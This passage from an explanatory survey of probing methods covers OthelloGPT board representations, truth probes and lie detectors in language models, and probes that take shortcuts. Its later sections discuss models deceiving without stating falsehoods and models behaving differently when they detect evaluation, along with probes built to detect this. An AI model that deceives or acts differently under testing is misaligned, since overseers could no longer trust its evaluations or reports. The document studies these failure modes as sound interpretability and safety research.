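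In games it hadn't seen, the model's most probable next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. To rule out memorisation, the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without the games that began with it. Its error rate was 0.02%. A copy trained on a much smaller collection of championship games made illegal predictions 5.17% of the time.

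### Reading the board

A disc can change colour many times, so the list of moves doesn't directly show who owns each square. Li and colleagues trained probes to predict from the representation of the latest move whether each square was empty, black or white. The table gives the share of squares the probes got wrong at the layer where each did best.

| Network | Linear probe | Probe with one hidden layer |
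|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random legal games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

Always guessing "empty" would be wrong for about 53% of squares, since on average about 30 of the 64 are empty. The random network is the more useful baseline. Adding a hidden layer to the probe hardly helped on that network, so the probe apparently couldn't compute the colour changes by itself. On the model trained on random games, the same kind of probe got only about one square per board wrong.

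The linear probe did only slightly better on the trained models than on the random one. Li and colleagues concluded that the model encodes the board, but in a form that is "nonlinear in an essential way".

### Editing the board

To find out whether the model uses this information, they edited it as follows.

1. Give the model the start of a game, and choose one square whose colour is to change.
2. At a middle layer, adjust the representation x of the latest move until the probe reads the new colour. The probe's weights stay fixed, and each adjustment is x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x. Here L is the difference between the probe's reading and the altered board, and α is the size of the step.
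3. Let the model compute the next layer, and edit the result in the same way. Continue to the last layer.
4. Count the N legal moves on the altered board, and compare them with the model's N most probable moves. The number of errors is the number of illegal moves on the model's list plus the number of legal moves missing from it.

The edits have to be repeated because later layers also receive information from earlier moves, which still reflects the original board. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) notes that editing just one layer also had some effect.

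| Altered boards | Errors per board without the edit | Errors per board with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable in a legal game | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Not reachable in any legal game | 2.59 | 0.06 |

Each illegal move on the list takes the place of a legal one, so every mistake counts as two errors. An average of 0.12 errors per board therefore means about one wrong move in every 17 boards.

This is much better evidence that the model uses the feature than a drop in accuracy. An edit that merely damaged the model would be very unlikely to produce the right moves for a different board. The unreachable boards also rule out that the edit just makes the model recall a similar game, because no legal game leads to them.

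Li and colleagues also edited one square at a time to see which squares affected a predicted move. In the model trained on random games, these were mostly the squares that made the move legal. In the championship model, many other squares mattered too, which is plausible because experts choose moves for strategic reasons.

### Mine and yours instead of black and white

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same model. They labelled each disc as belonging to the player to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), instead of as black or white. With these labels, a linear probe got up to 99.6% of squares right, compared with 75.0% with the old labels.

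Some arithmetic shows why the labels matter so much. For an occupied square, let m be +1 if the disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let p be +1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. Then

colour = m × p

where +1 stands for black and −1 for white. Predicting the colour therefore means finding out whether m and p agree. As the two-number example in the first section showed, a linear probe can't do this even if it can read both numbers perfectly, but a probe with a hidden layer can. That accounts for both of Li and colleagues' results.

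A square stays occupied once a player has used it, so even a linear probe can easily tell which squares are empty. This explains the linear probe's score. If the probe identified the empty squares (about 47%) and guessed the colour of the rest, it would be right for about 47% + 53% / 2 ≈ 73% of squares. Linear probes achieved about this score on the random network and only slightly more on the trained one.

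The linear probe's failure was a correct result about black and white, but it didn't justify concluding that the board has no linear encoding. Nanda and colleagues call this the danger of "projecting our preconceptions". Black and white seem natural to someone looking at a board, but "mine" and "yours" are more convenient for predicting legal moves because the same rule then works for both players. Some of the model's attention heads, the components that gather information from earlier moves, also draw only on the current player's moves or only on the opponent's.

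Whether an encoding counts as linear can depend on which quantity the researcher treats as the property. Nanda and colleagues imagine a model of gravity that contains a number equal to the square of the distance between two objects. This number is a non-linear encoding of distance but a linear encoding of squared distance, which is the quantity in Newton's law.

### Adding a direction

Researchers who keep trying new labels may eventually find some that work by accident, so an intervention is a useful check. With a linear probe it is also simple. Nanda and colleagues added the probe's direction for the desired label to the representation at each layer:

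x′ = x + αw

Here w is the direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty", and α sets the strength. Changing a disc's owner this way reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10 per board, close to the 0.12 achieved by the more complicated method. Erasing a disc reduced them from 2.73 to 0.02.

They also found a direction for discs that had just changed colour. When they subtracted it, as if the latest move hadn't captured a certain disc, the errors fell from 1.69 to 0.49. The model apparently uses this information too, though this edit worked less well.

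A successful edit doesn't prove that the probe has found exactly the direction the model uses. *MetaOthello* (2026) repeats the experiment on models that learned more than one variant of the game. Edits made with one variant's probes worked nearly as well in another variant as edits made with that variant's own probes, even when the two sets of directions were only moderately similar.

### How much of the score needs the model

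Nanda and colleagues also report a baseline from a network with random weights, but its accuracy of 34% to 37% is lower than that of always answering "empty". A properly trained probe should do at least as well as that constant answer, so this baseline is of little use.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, provides a more demanding one. It comes from classifiers that receive a summary of the moves, including who placed a disc on each square and how long ago, but never work out which discs changed colour. They got 80% of squares right with the labels black, white and empty, and 81% with mine, yours and empty. Garg then calculates how much of the remaining gap a probe closes:

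share recovered = (probe accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

When squares were labelled black or white, the linear probe scored 74%, below the baseline, so its score isn't evidence that the model keeps track of captures. A non-linear probe scored 89%, closing 45% of the gap between the baseline and perfect accuracy. When squares were labelled mine or yours, a linear probe scored 99% and closed 92% of the gap. Garg's probes had less training data than the original ones, which may explain why the non-linear probe did worse than Li and colleagues'. A baseline that used simple rules to guess at captures would also score higher than this one.

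### Legal moves without a complete board

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the usual account of the model, in which it first updates its representation of the board and then uses that to predict legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that this account doesn't always fit. They looked for the earliest layer from which their probes could read all 64 squares correctly, and the earliest from which the model's output layer gave the right moves. From about the middle of the game, the right moves sometimes appeared at an earlier layer than the complete board, and this became more common towards the end of the game.

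The model still uses its representation of the board late in the game, since editing it then reduced the errors from 1.99 to 0.11. Simpler rules might be enough at that stage, because few squares are empty and most of them may be legal moves. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model has several ways to find legal moves, or that it makes a rough prediction in early layers and uses the board to refine it later.

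The model's predictions also get somewhat worse late in the game. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, measured the total probability the model gives to illegal moves, a stricter test than checking only its top choice. This probability rose to 7.1% by move 58.

In 2024, other researchers studied the model's individual neurons and described what it had learned as a "bag of heuristics", meaning many narrow rules rather than one general procedure. Cao and colleagues describe a neuron from that work that responds to a capturing move by changing the encoded owner of the captured discs. Such rules are compatible with the editing results, because a model can build a representation of the board from them and still use it. But the rules may fail in unusual positions.

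The championship model gives more reason for doubt. According to Cao and colleagues, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) found that this model could accept a move after one opening but reject it after another that led to the same board. It also produced mostly invalid games when the researchers replaced a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones. The model trained on random games treated different openings that led to the same board as the same state. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026), which studies chess models, warns that probes can overstate a model's grasp of a game.

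### Testing what a model learns next

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, don't read the representation at all. They reason that a model that has learned the board should build on it when it learns something new from a few examples. Their test, which they call an inductive bias probe, works like this:

1. Give each distinct board a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune the model on 100 move sequences labelled by the boards they lead to.
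3. Record which labels it predicts for other sequences.
4. Repeat with 100 different sets of labels, starting from the original model each time.

If two sequences lead to the same board, a model that relies on the board should always give them the same label. If they lead to different boards, the labels should match only about half the time. Vafa and colleagues therefore calculate two scores:

respecting the board = share of same-board pairs that get the same label

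distinguishing boards = 1 − share of different-board pairs that get the same label

They rescale both so that 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. One advantage is that the test's result doesn't depend on whether the researcher describes the board as black and white or as mine and yours, because the test only uses whether two boards are the same.

| Transformer | Respecting the board | Distinguishing boards |
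|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.708 | 0.843 |
| Trained on Othello moves | 0.703 | 0.624 |

This transformer was larger than Li and colleagues' model, and 99.9% of its top predictions were legal. After training on Othello moves, it was no better at treating identical boards alike and had become worse at distinguishing different ones. It was especially likely to confuse boards that have the same legal moves, scoring 0.458 at distinguishing those pairs and 0.625 on other pairs. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model groups positions by their legal next moves rather than by the full board.

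There are two reasons to be careful with this conclusion. First, the untrained transformer scored higher even though it had learned nothing about Othello, so a high score is no evidence of a board model. Second, a model that encodes each square separately could still score low at distinguishing boards. The test sequences all come from different orders of the same opening moves, so many of the boards are similar. The model would represent similar boards similarly and might give them the same label, but because the labels are random, it would score higher by treating the boards as unrelated.

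In the same paper, Vafa and colleagues also report that Othello training made it much easier for a transformer to learn facts about the board. When fine-tuned to say which colour had more discs, the trained transformer reached 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for one that started untrained. On whether Black had more discs in the top or bottom half, the accuracies were 96.5% and 85.5%. Models with better scores on the paper's test tended to do better on these tasks, but the comparison covered only five types of network.

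The editing and fine-tuning results don't contradict each other. Li and colleagues showed by editing that the model uses an encoded board to choose its next move, while Vafa and colleagues used fine-tuning to test whether a model relies on the board when it learns a new task.

In the same paper, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer that predicted the orbits of planets almost perfectly but didn't learn Newton's law of gravity. In a reply, *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute this largely to the training setup. The original model received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, with nothing to indicate which were close together. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, added noise to the training inputs and let the model see only the most recent positions. Their model then encoded gravitational forces, while models that could see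 a long stretch of the orbit fitted ellipses to it. The failure with planets was therefore not a general limit of transformers, but these experiments don't show whether a different setup would also change the Othello results.

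## Truth probes in language models

The Othello researchers could check their probes against the board state, which the rules determine exactly. Other researchers have probed language models for a much broader property, whether a statement is true. Language models often produce false statements, sometimes because they lack the right information and sometimes despite having it. If their representations carry a general signal of truth, a probe for it could tell these cases apart and serve as a lie detector.

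### Training a truth probe

Researchers train a truth probe using the procedure in the first section, on statements that people can confidently label as true or false, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya". They usually store the representation of the last word or the full stop. As Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) explain in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, these models process text from left to right, so the representation of an earlier word can't reflect the rest of the statement.

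Azaria and Mitchell (2023) built an early probe of this kind in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. They collected 6,084 statements about six topics: animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, scientific facts and inventions. Their probe had three hidden layers. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it couldn't succeed by memorising facts about the test topic. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), they tested probes on five middle to top layers of two models with about 7 billion weights each.

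*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) reports that the probe was correct about 71% of the time, compared with 53% for asking the model directly after showing it five examples. The gap suggests that the model's representations contain information about truth that its answers don't fully reflect. But the comparison favours the probe, which was trained on about 5,000 labelled statements instead of five.

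### Negated statements

Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the probe on LLaMA 30B, a larger model, and tested it on negated statements about scientific facts and companies. For example, "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true. The table shows the results for the fourth-to-last layer.

| Topic of the test statements | Original statements | Negated statements | Negated statements, after extra training |
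|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| Companies | 76.6% | 46.0% | 62.9% |

Across the three layers tested, five of six probes did worse than guessing on negated statements. A probe unaffected by the word "not" would rate a negated statement the same as the original, so it would be right on only about 18% of the negated facts. The actual accuracy was 37%, so negation did change some of the ratings, but far too few.

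For the last column, the researchers added the original versions of the test statements to the training data, along with negated statements about the other topic. The probes still did only a little better than guessing. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the original probes had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training statements but not elsewhere, much as a classifier may learn to detect grass instead of cows.

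They found a similar problem in a method that uses no labels. Burns and colleagues (2022) had trained probes on pairs made up of a statement and its negation. If p⁺ and p⁻ are the probe's ratings for the two, training minimises

loss = (1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the two ratings add up to 1, and the second is small when one of them is close to 0. A probe for truth would make both terms small, but so would a probe that detects the word "not". In Levinstein and Herrmann's test, a probe on the last layer gave statements without a negation an average rating of 0.97 and those with one 0.04. It achieved a very low loss but was right only 55% of the time. Burns and colleagues had rescaled the representations to hide the negation from the probe, but this didn't work in Levinstein and Herrmann's test.

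### A shared direction for truth

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, made a stronger case for a general signal. They wrote simple statements from fixed templates, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", "x is larger than y" and "The Spanish word [word] means [English word]", and versions with the opposite meaning. They studied three sizes of LLaMA-2, with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights.

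When Marks and Tegmark plotted the representations, true and false statements of one type usually formed separate clusters, but the direction separating them sometimes differed between types. In the 13-billion-weight model, the direction from false to true for "larger than" statements was opposite to the one for "smaller than" statements, while in the 70-billion-weight model both types shared a direction. Marks and Tegmark suggest that smaller models encode things such as how closely two words are associated. A close association goes with truth in statements like "Beijing is in China" and with falsehood in statements like "Beijing is not in China".

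If probes rely on association rather than truth, training them on statements together with their opposites should help, because association then no longer predicts the label. Training this way did help. In the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers, both "larger" and "smaller", correctly classified more than 95% of the statements about Spanish words. This is probably the best evidence from probe accuracy for a general signal of truth, because the two kinds of statement have so little in common.

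The researchers also checked whether the probes merely detected probable text. They trained other probes to tell likely from unlikely final words in text that made no factual claims. These probes separated true from false statements well in the Spanish translations, where a statement's truth had a correlation of 0.95 with the probability the 70-billion-weight model gave it. In the negated translations the correlation was −0.89, because a model tends to give the usual word a high probability even after "not". The probes for likely text did worse than chance where truth and probability conflicted like this, so the truth probes had detected something more than probability.

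In 2024, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal*, answered the problem of negation directly. They found that affirmative and negated statements separate along different directions, and they describe a representation as

h(x) ≈ μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

Here μ is an average, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general direction t_G has the same effect for affirmative and negated statements, while the effect of t_P reverses for negated ones.

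This can push a probe below chance. For example, suppose t_G is (1, 0), t_P is (0, 1.2), and μ is zero. A true affirmative statement is then at (1, 1.2) and a false one at (−1, −1.2). A probe trained only on affirmative statements might learn the weights (1, 1.2). A true negated statement is at (1, −1.2), so its score is 1 − 1.44 = −0.44 and the probe classifies it as false. The probe misclassifies every negated statement, though one with the weights (1, 0) would classify all the statements correctly.

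Bürger and colleagues estimate both directions from affirmative and negated statements and classify mainly by t_G. They report 94% accuracy on simple statements and 95% on more complex lies.

This explains the failure on negated statements, but it only partly answers Levinstein and Herrmann, who had expected more varied training data to produce better probes. Their deeper objection is that researchers can train and test probes only on statements whose truth they are sure of. Such statements also tend to be commonly believed, easy to check online and accepted by scientists. A probe that detected any of these properties would score well, and researchers can't remove all of the overlap without using statements that nobody can label reliably. Marks and Tegmark agree that their data can't separate truth from "commonly believed" or "verifiable". Wording also remains a problem, since *LLM Knowledge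 is Brittle* (2025) tests truth probes on altered versions of the same statements and concludes that representations of truthfulness depend on superficial resemblance.

### Making a model treat false statements as true

Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the models use the directions their probes found. To find where to intervene, they first gave a model a prompt that ended by asking whether "The city of Chicago is in Canada" is true, and replaced its representations one at a time with those from the same prompt about Toronto. The answer moved towards "TRUE" when they replaced a representation at the city's name, at the end of the statement, or at the end of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. They guessed that the representations at the end of the statement hold its truth value.

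They then took a probe trained on one kind of statement, such as those about cities, and tested its direction on the Spanish translations. For a false translation, they added the direction to the representations at the end of the statement, and for a true one they subtracted it. If D is the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE", the effect on false statements is

effect = (D for edited false statements − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

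An effect of 0 means the edit did nothing. An effect of 1 means the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labelled true ones. An analogous formula measures edits meant to make the model label true statements "FALSE".

They compared logistic regression with what they call a mass-mean probe. Like mean projection, it uses the difference between two average representations, here those of the true and the false statements.

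| Training data | Probe | 13B: false to true | 13B: true to false | 70B: false to true | 70B: true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Mass-mean | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and their negations | Mass-mean | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
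| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Mass-mean | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

A direction learned from statements about cities could almost completely reverse a model's judgement of Spanish vocabulary. The two kinds of probe classified the translations about equally well, but the mass-mean direction usually had more effect on the model's judgement.

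The reason may be that the best direction for reading a property isn't the best one for changing it. Suppose a representation is y(1, 0) + f(1, 1), where y is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and f is an unrelated feature that averages 0. A probe with weights (1, −1) cancels f and reads y perfectly. But adding (1, −1) to a false statement's representation raises y from −1 to +1 and also lowers f by 1. Subtracting the average false representation from the average true one gives (2, 0), and adding that instead changes only y.

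The last row of the table casts doubt on the claim that the edits work by changing the model's representation of truth. The mass-mean direction for likely text comes from data without any factual claims, yet it moved the smaller model's answers by 0.70 and 0.54. Marks and Tegmark point to the strong correlation between truth and probability in the Spanish translations as a possible explanation. Repeating the edits on the negated translations, where the correlation is strongly negative, would better test whether the models respond to truth or probability.

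### Splitting a truth probe into features

The sparse autoencoder from the first section, which rewrites a representation as a sum of features, can also split up a probe's score. If feature i has the direction dᵢ and the activity fᵢ, a probe with weights w gives the score

w · h(x) ≈ Σ fᵢ (w · dᵢ)

Tiwari and colleagues used this to decompose Bürger's general direction t_G in Gemma 2 9B, with a sparse autoencoder of 16,384 features. As the first section reported, most of the features best aligned with the probe were not among those that affected the answer most, and removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped far more answers than removing those best aligned with the probe. Still, the top 200 features on each list had 22 in common, well above the two or three expected by chance.

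However, the probe ranking uses only the size of w · dᵢ and ignores how active a feature is. The researchers therefore also selected features by how much they contribute to the probe's score, which depends on both. The table compares the results of removing 16 features chosen in different ways and of removing the whole direction.

| What was removed | Answers flipped | Relative change in the probe's score |
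|---|---|---|
| The whole direction t_G | 18.1% | |
| Features that contribute most to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Features ranked high by both probe and output | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Features best aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Features to which the output is most sensitive | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random features | 0.8% | under 0.01 |

This makes the finding less damaging to truth probes than it first appeared. The 16 features that contribute most to the probe's score flipped more answers than any other set of 16, and almost as many as the whole direction, so the model seems to use part of what this probe reads. But a large probe weight alone doesn't show that the model uses the corresponding feature.

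The weights may not be well defined. Tiwari and colleagues also trained truth probes by logistic regression and varied the penalty on large weights. The probes' accuracy on their training data stayed between 98% and 100%, but the 30 most important features of the probe with the strongest penalty barely overlapped with those of a probe trained without a penalty.

The experiment is also weaker evidence about deception than its setting implies. The researchers had instructed the model to answer wrongly, but it mostly just answered "True", doing so for 710 of a sample of 800 statements, and was right 40% of the time. When they removed the shared features, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way, and the model became slightly less accurate. The features therefore seem to push the answer towards "True", and removing them didn't make the model honest.

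### Answering as a scholar of the year 1500

Another way to test truth probes is to give a model a persona, which can lead it to label false statements as true. Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, asked models from four families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo) to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. The persona raised the share of falsehoods believed at the time that the models labelled true from 3–6% to 41–89%, and the truth probes' readings also shifted towards "true".

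Ghosh tested whether the persona changes the model's answers by changing its signal of truth. Removing the truth directions from the representations reduced the persona's effect on the answers by only 0% to 13%. If the persona worked through that signal, removing the directions should have eliminated most of its effect.

The probe may have been in the wrong place, since the model produces its answer at the end of the prompt, not at the statement. Ghosh therefore tried another truth probe at the answer's position. Its readings correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94, but it accounted for only 1% to 18% of the persona's effect. The results were similar when the models wrote full sentences and when Ghosh induced the persona by fine-tuning. A probe can thus predict a model's answers very well even when the model relies mostly on something else to produce them.

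These results need not conflict with Marks and Tegmark's edits, which changed answers almost completely, because adding a direction tests whether the model responds to it, while removing it tests whether the model can answer without it. Suppose a model stores a truth value twice, as a and b, each +1 for true and −1 for false, and answers with the sign of 0.6a + 0.4b. A probe finds only a. For a false statement, adding 2 to a changes the sum from −1 to 0.2, so the answer flips. Setting a to 0 instead leaves a sum of −0.4, so the answer stays the same.

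The small effect of removal doesn't prove that truth plays no part in the scholar's answers, because a model may keep a second copy of a property or encode it in a form that linear erasure misses, as the experiments on BERT showed. Ghosh used only linear probes and is fairly confident that the effect exists in these models, but less certain about the mechanism. The removal does show that the answers don't depend mainly on the directions these probes read.

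### Truth, belief or the next answer

When a model answers an ordinary question correctly, three things coincide: whether the statement is true, whether the speaker believes it, and whether the model is about to call it true. A probe trained on these cases could be tracking any of the three. Personas and instructions to answer wrongly provide examples where they differ. For the statement "The Sun goes round the Earth", the readings should be as follows.

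| What the probe tracks | Ordinary question | Scholar of 1500 | Instruction to answer wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | false | false | false |
| What the speaker believes | false | true | false |
| What the model will answer | false | true | true |

The middle column is evidence against the probes tracking plain truth, because the outputs of Ghosh's probes changed with the persona although the facts stayed the same. *Persona Perspectives* (2026) reports related shifts for political personas. For each of eight models, it used the layer where probes worked best on ordinary statements and compared the probes' ratings of controversial statements under a liberal and a conservative persona. Every significant difference between the personas went in the expected direction, except with a linear truth probe on a small Gemma model. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) also describes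 truth directions as sensitive to context, and warns that a probe may find an evaluation of truth from a perspective other than the model's own.

The last column should separate what the model believes from the answer it is about to give. In Tiwari's experiment, t_G distinguished true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98, although the model mostly answered "True" whatever the facts. So the probe wasn't simply detecting the model's answer. But the researchers fitted it only on prompts that called for a wrong answer, so the required answer was always the opposite of the truth. A direction for the required answer would give the same AUROC with its sign reversed. To distinguish truth from the required answer, one would have to train the probe on ordinary prompts and see whether its readings reverse on deceptive ones.

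On this evidence, "what the current speaker would accept as true" seems to describe the probe's readings better than "truth" or "what the model will answer". But it only describes the readings. The probe might be picking up how well a statement suits its context, since a statement that the Sun goes round the Earth also fits better in a text by a scholar of 1500. Marks and Tegmark's control for likely text doesn't exclude this, because it didn't involve personas.

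Calling such a reading the model's own belief requires further justification. Levinstein and Herrmann allow that language models may have beliefs, since keeping track of what is true could help a model predict text. But they adopt the philosopher Harding's three conditions for a pattern to represent truth: it must carry information about truth, the model must use it, and it must be possible for it to be wrong. They illustrate the second condition with a man who forecasts share prices by reversing the advice of his uncle, who is always mistaken. The forecasts are accurate and rest entirely on what the uncle says, but they aren't the uncle's beliefs, because the uncle acts on his own predictions. Ghosh's results raise the same doubt about whether models use the information that truth probes find, at least when a model plays a character.

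A lie detector has to work even when a model departs from its usual role. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that models encode traits such as assertiveness differently under different personas, so a probe built on the standard assistant may become less reliable for other characters. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) conclude from tests of lie detectors that current ones can't support confident claims about what models believe.

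*Truth is not a direction* (Jansma, 2026) adapts an argument by the logician Alfred Tarski to show that no probe can be right about every sentence. A sentence can state of itself that the probe doesn't rate it true. If the probe rates it true, the sentence is false, and if the probe doesn't, the sentence is true. The argument is sound, but it applies to any fixed method of sorting sentences into true and false, and it gives no reason to distrust a probe on statements about cities.

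A more practical limit is that a model can deceive without saying anything false, and even a perfect truth probe would rate such statements true. Berger (2026) tested three open models in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* and found that some could reliably mislead in this way.

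## Probes that take shortcuts of their own

Many truth probes failed on negated statements because they had learned a pattern that held only in their training data. Any probe can learn such a shortcut, because it is also a trained model.

### Digits whose texture gives away the answer

Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, planted such a shortcut. They drew handwritten digits in ten textures, one for each digit, and converted the images into ten kinds of frozen representation. They trained logistic probes to identify the digit, varying how often the texture matched the digit in the probes' training data. In the conflict examples, the texture belonged to a different digit. The table shows averages over the ten representations.

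| Texture matches digit in training | Accuracy on new images like the training data | Accuracy on conflict examples | Conflict examples named after their texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61.7% | 58.9% | 5.1% |
| 50% | 86.1% | 50.5% | 17.4% |
| 75% | 91.2% | 38.3% | 31.3% |
| 100% | 98.7% | 0.5% | 97.5% |

With ten digits, a 10% match rate is chance, so texture carries no information about the digit in the first row. In the last row, texture always predicts the digit, and the probes learned almost nothing but texture.

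All four rows use the same representations, so the differences come entirely from the probe data. The last row is therefore little evidence that the frozen networks rely on texture, and the first row shows that digit shape was available in those representations too. Of the ten representations, one was the raw pixels and two came from networks with random weights, so three involved no training. Park and colleagues say that such an experiment tests how easily one can fit a shortcut to a representation, not how the network developed.

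To study the networks themselves, they trained whole networks on photographs with a texture laid over each one. When the texture matched the object in 10% of the training images, the networks got 30.5% of conflict examples right, compared with 8.8% when it matched in 75%. After one more pass through images whose texture always matched, the first group's accuracy on conflict examples fell from 30.5% to 4.7%.

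### Reading whatever colour is in the patch

Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026), in *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, found an unplanned shortcut. They studied models that answer questions about images, mainly Qwen3-VL 8B, using diagrams of five coloured, lettered nodes connected by arrows. The model divides an image into patches and computes a representation of each one. One probe had to predict the colour of node A, out of eight possible colours, from the representation of a single patch.

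The probe was 100% accurate on some patches because it output whatever colour the patch contained. The test diagrams couldn't expose this shortcut because node A was in the same place in every diagram of a test set. The patches there always showed the right colour, so the probe could answer correctly without identifying the node.

A rough count shows why the probe learned this. Suppose node colours are random and 1,000 training patches each show part of a red node. In about 200 of them the node is A, so the right answer is red. In the other 800, A is a different node and could have any of the eight colours, so the right answer is red in about 100. Answering "red" is therefore right about 300 times, and answering any other colour about 100 times.

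The researchers solved the problem by adding an equal number of diagrams without a node A, labelled "not applicable". In the example, this adds 1,000 more red patches for which "red" is wrong. A probe that detects only the local colour now scores highest by always predicting "not applicable", which is wrong for every test diagram. To do better, a probe has to detect whether the patch belongs to node A.

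With the new training data, the patches where probes could read node A's properties were the ones around node A, and they moved with it when the researchers put it on the other side of the diagram. Replacing the representations of these patches with an average one also made the model's answers less accurate. For questions about the node's shape, doing this in the middle and last layers of the part that processes the image lowered accuracy by 47 to 56 points more than replacing random patches did. This shows that the model's answers depend on those patches, but not that the model uses the directions the probes found, because the replacement removes everything else in the patches too.

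The results for arrows are weaker. The model identified an arrow's direction correctly only 53.9% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and Yoshida and colleagues conclude that its representations contain information it fails to use. But they compare the accuracy of the best patch in each layer with plain guessing. With 200 test diagrams, the best of 100 independent guessers would get about 59% right. In the image part of the model, the best-patch scores for properties of arrows were mostly not far above guessing, so a baseline that also takes the best of many patches might remove some of the apparent signal.

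### Pairs of prompts that differ in whether they read as a test

Developers test language models before releasing them, and the results are misleading if a model behaves differently when it detects a test. Researchers have therefore looked for a signal of being tested in models' representations. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built a probe for this from 16 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair contain the same task. One presents it as real use, with a phrase such as "You are talking to a real user", and the other as a test, with a phrase such as "You are talking to an AI evaluator". If h is the representation of a prompt's last token at some layer, then

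v = (1/16) Σ [h(real-use prompt i) − h(test prompt i)], summed over the 16 pairs

score(x) = h(x) · v / ‖v‖

where ‖v‖ is the length of v. A high score means that the prompt looks like real use, and a low score that it looks like a test.

They tried this direction on 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, and 100 from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The AUROC at the best layer was above 0.7 in all six models they studied, which have 7 to 49 billion weights. In three of the four models where they tried it, pushing the representations towards the test side also made the model mention more often that it was being tested.

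MASK and WildChat differ in topic, style and length as well as purpose. Heidari and colleagues think these differences are unlikely to explain the result, because the two prompts in each of their pairs match in all three respects. But matched pairs don't always lead to the same direction, so this argument isn't reassuring.

### How much the wording matters

In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) wrote six descriptions of a test and six of real use, and matched them in all 36 possible pairs, using the same tasks for every pair. Two directions built from the same pair, each with a different half of the tasks, were almost identical, with a cosine of 0.9995 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). Directions from different pairs had a cosine of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees.

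The wording also changed the conclusions about models. The next table shows results for four sizes of Qwen2.5, with the test always described as a trial that human supervisors watch. The score is the largest distance between the AUROC and 0.5 at any layer, so a score of 0.2 means an AUROC of 0.7 or 0.3.

| Description of real use | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
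| An agent in the middle of a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | 0.94 |
| A request from an application | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher who chose the first description would report that larger models are more aware of being tested, and one who chose the last would report the opposite. Of the 36 combinations, 21 gave a positive correlation and 15 a negative one. A correlation over four models normally means little, but each wording's trend was much the same on separate halves of the test prompts, so the trends aren't just noise from the choice of prompts.

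Two earlier studies disagree in this way. Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) found that the score rises with model size, while Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, found that it falls. Both correlations are within the range that Noël got by changing only the wording. The two studies also used different sets of models, so wording may not fully explain the disagreement.

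Even when the tasks match, the descriptions differ in other ways. A supervised trial, for example, differs from a private chat in tone and subject, and the direction includes those differences. According to Noël, comparing models reliably takes at least nine wordings, even on a generous assumption about how much the models differ. Adding more test prompts hardly helps.

The prompts used for scoring also allow a shortcut. Noël and both earlier studies used the same 400 prompts from a public dataset. The test prompts are artificial multiple-choice questions, and the others are real requests. A classifier that only counted words separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.993. It associated words such as "choice" with tests and words such as "write" and "me" with real use.

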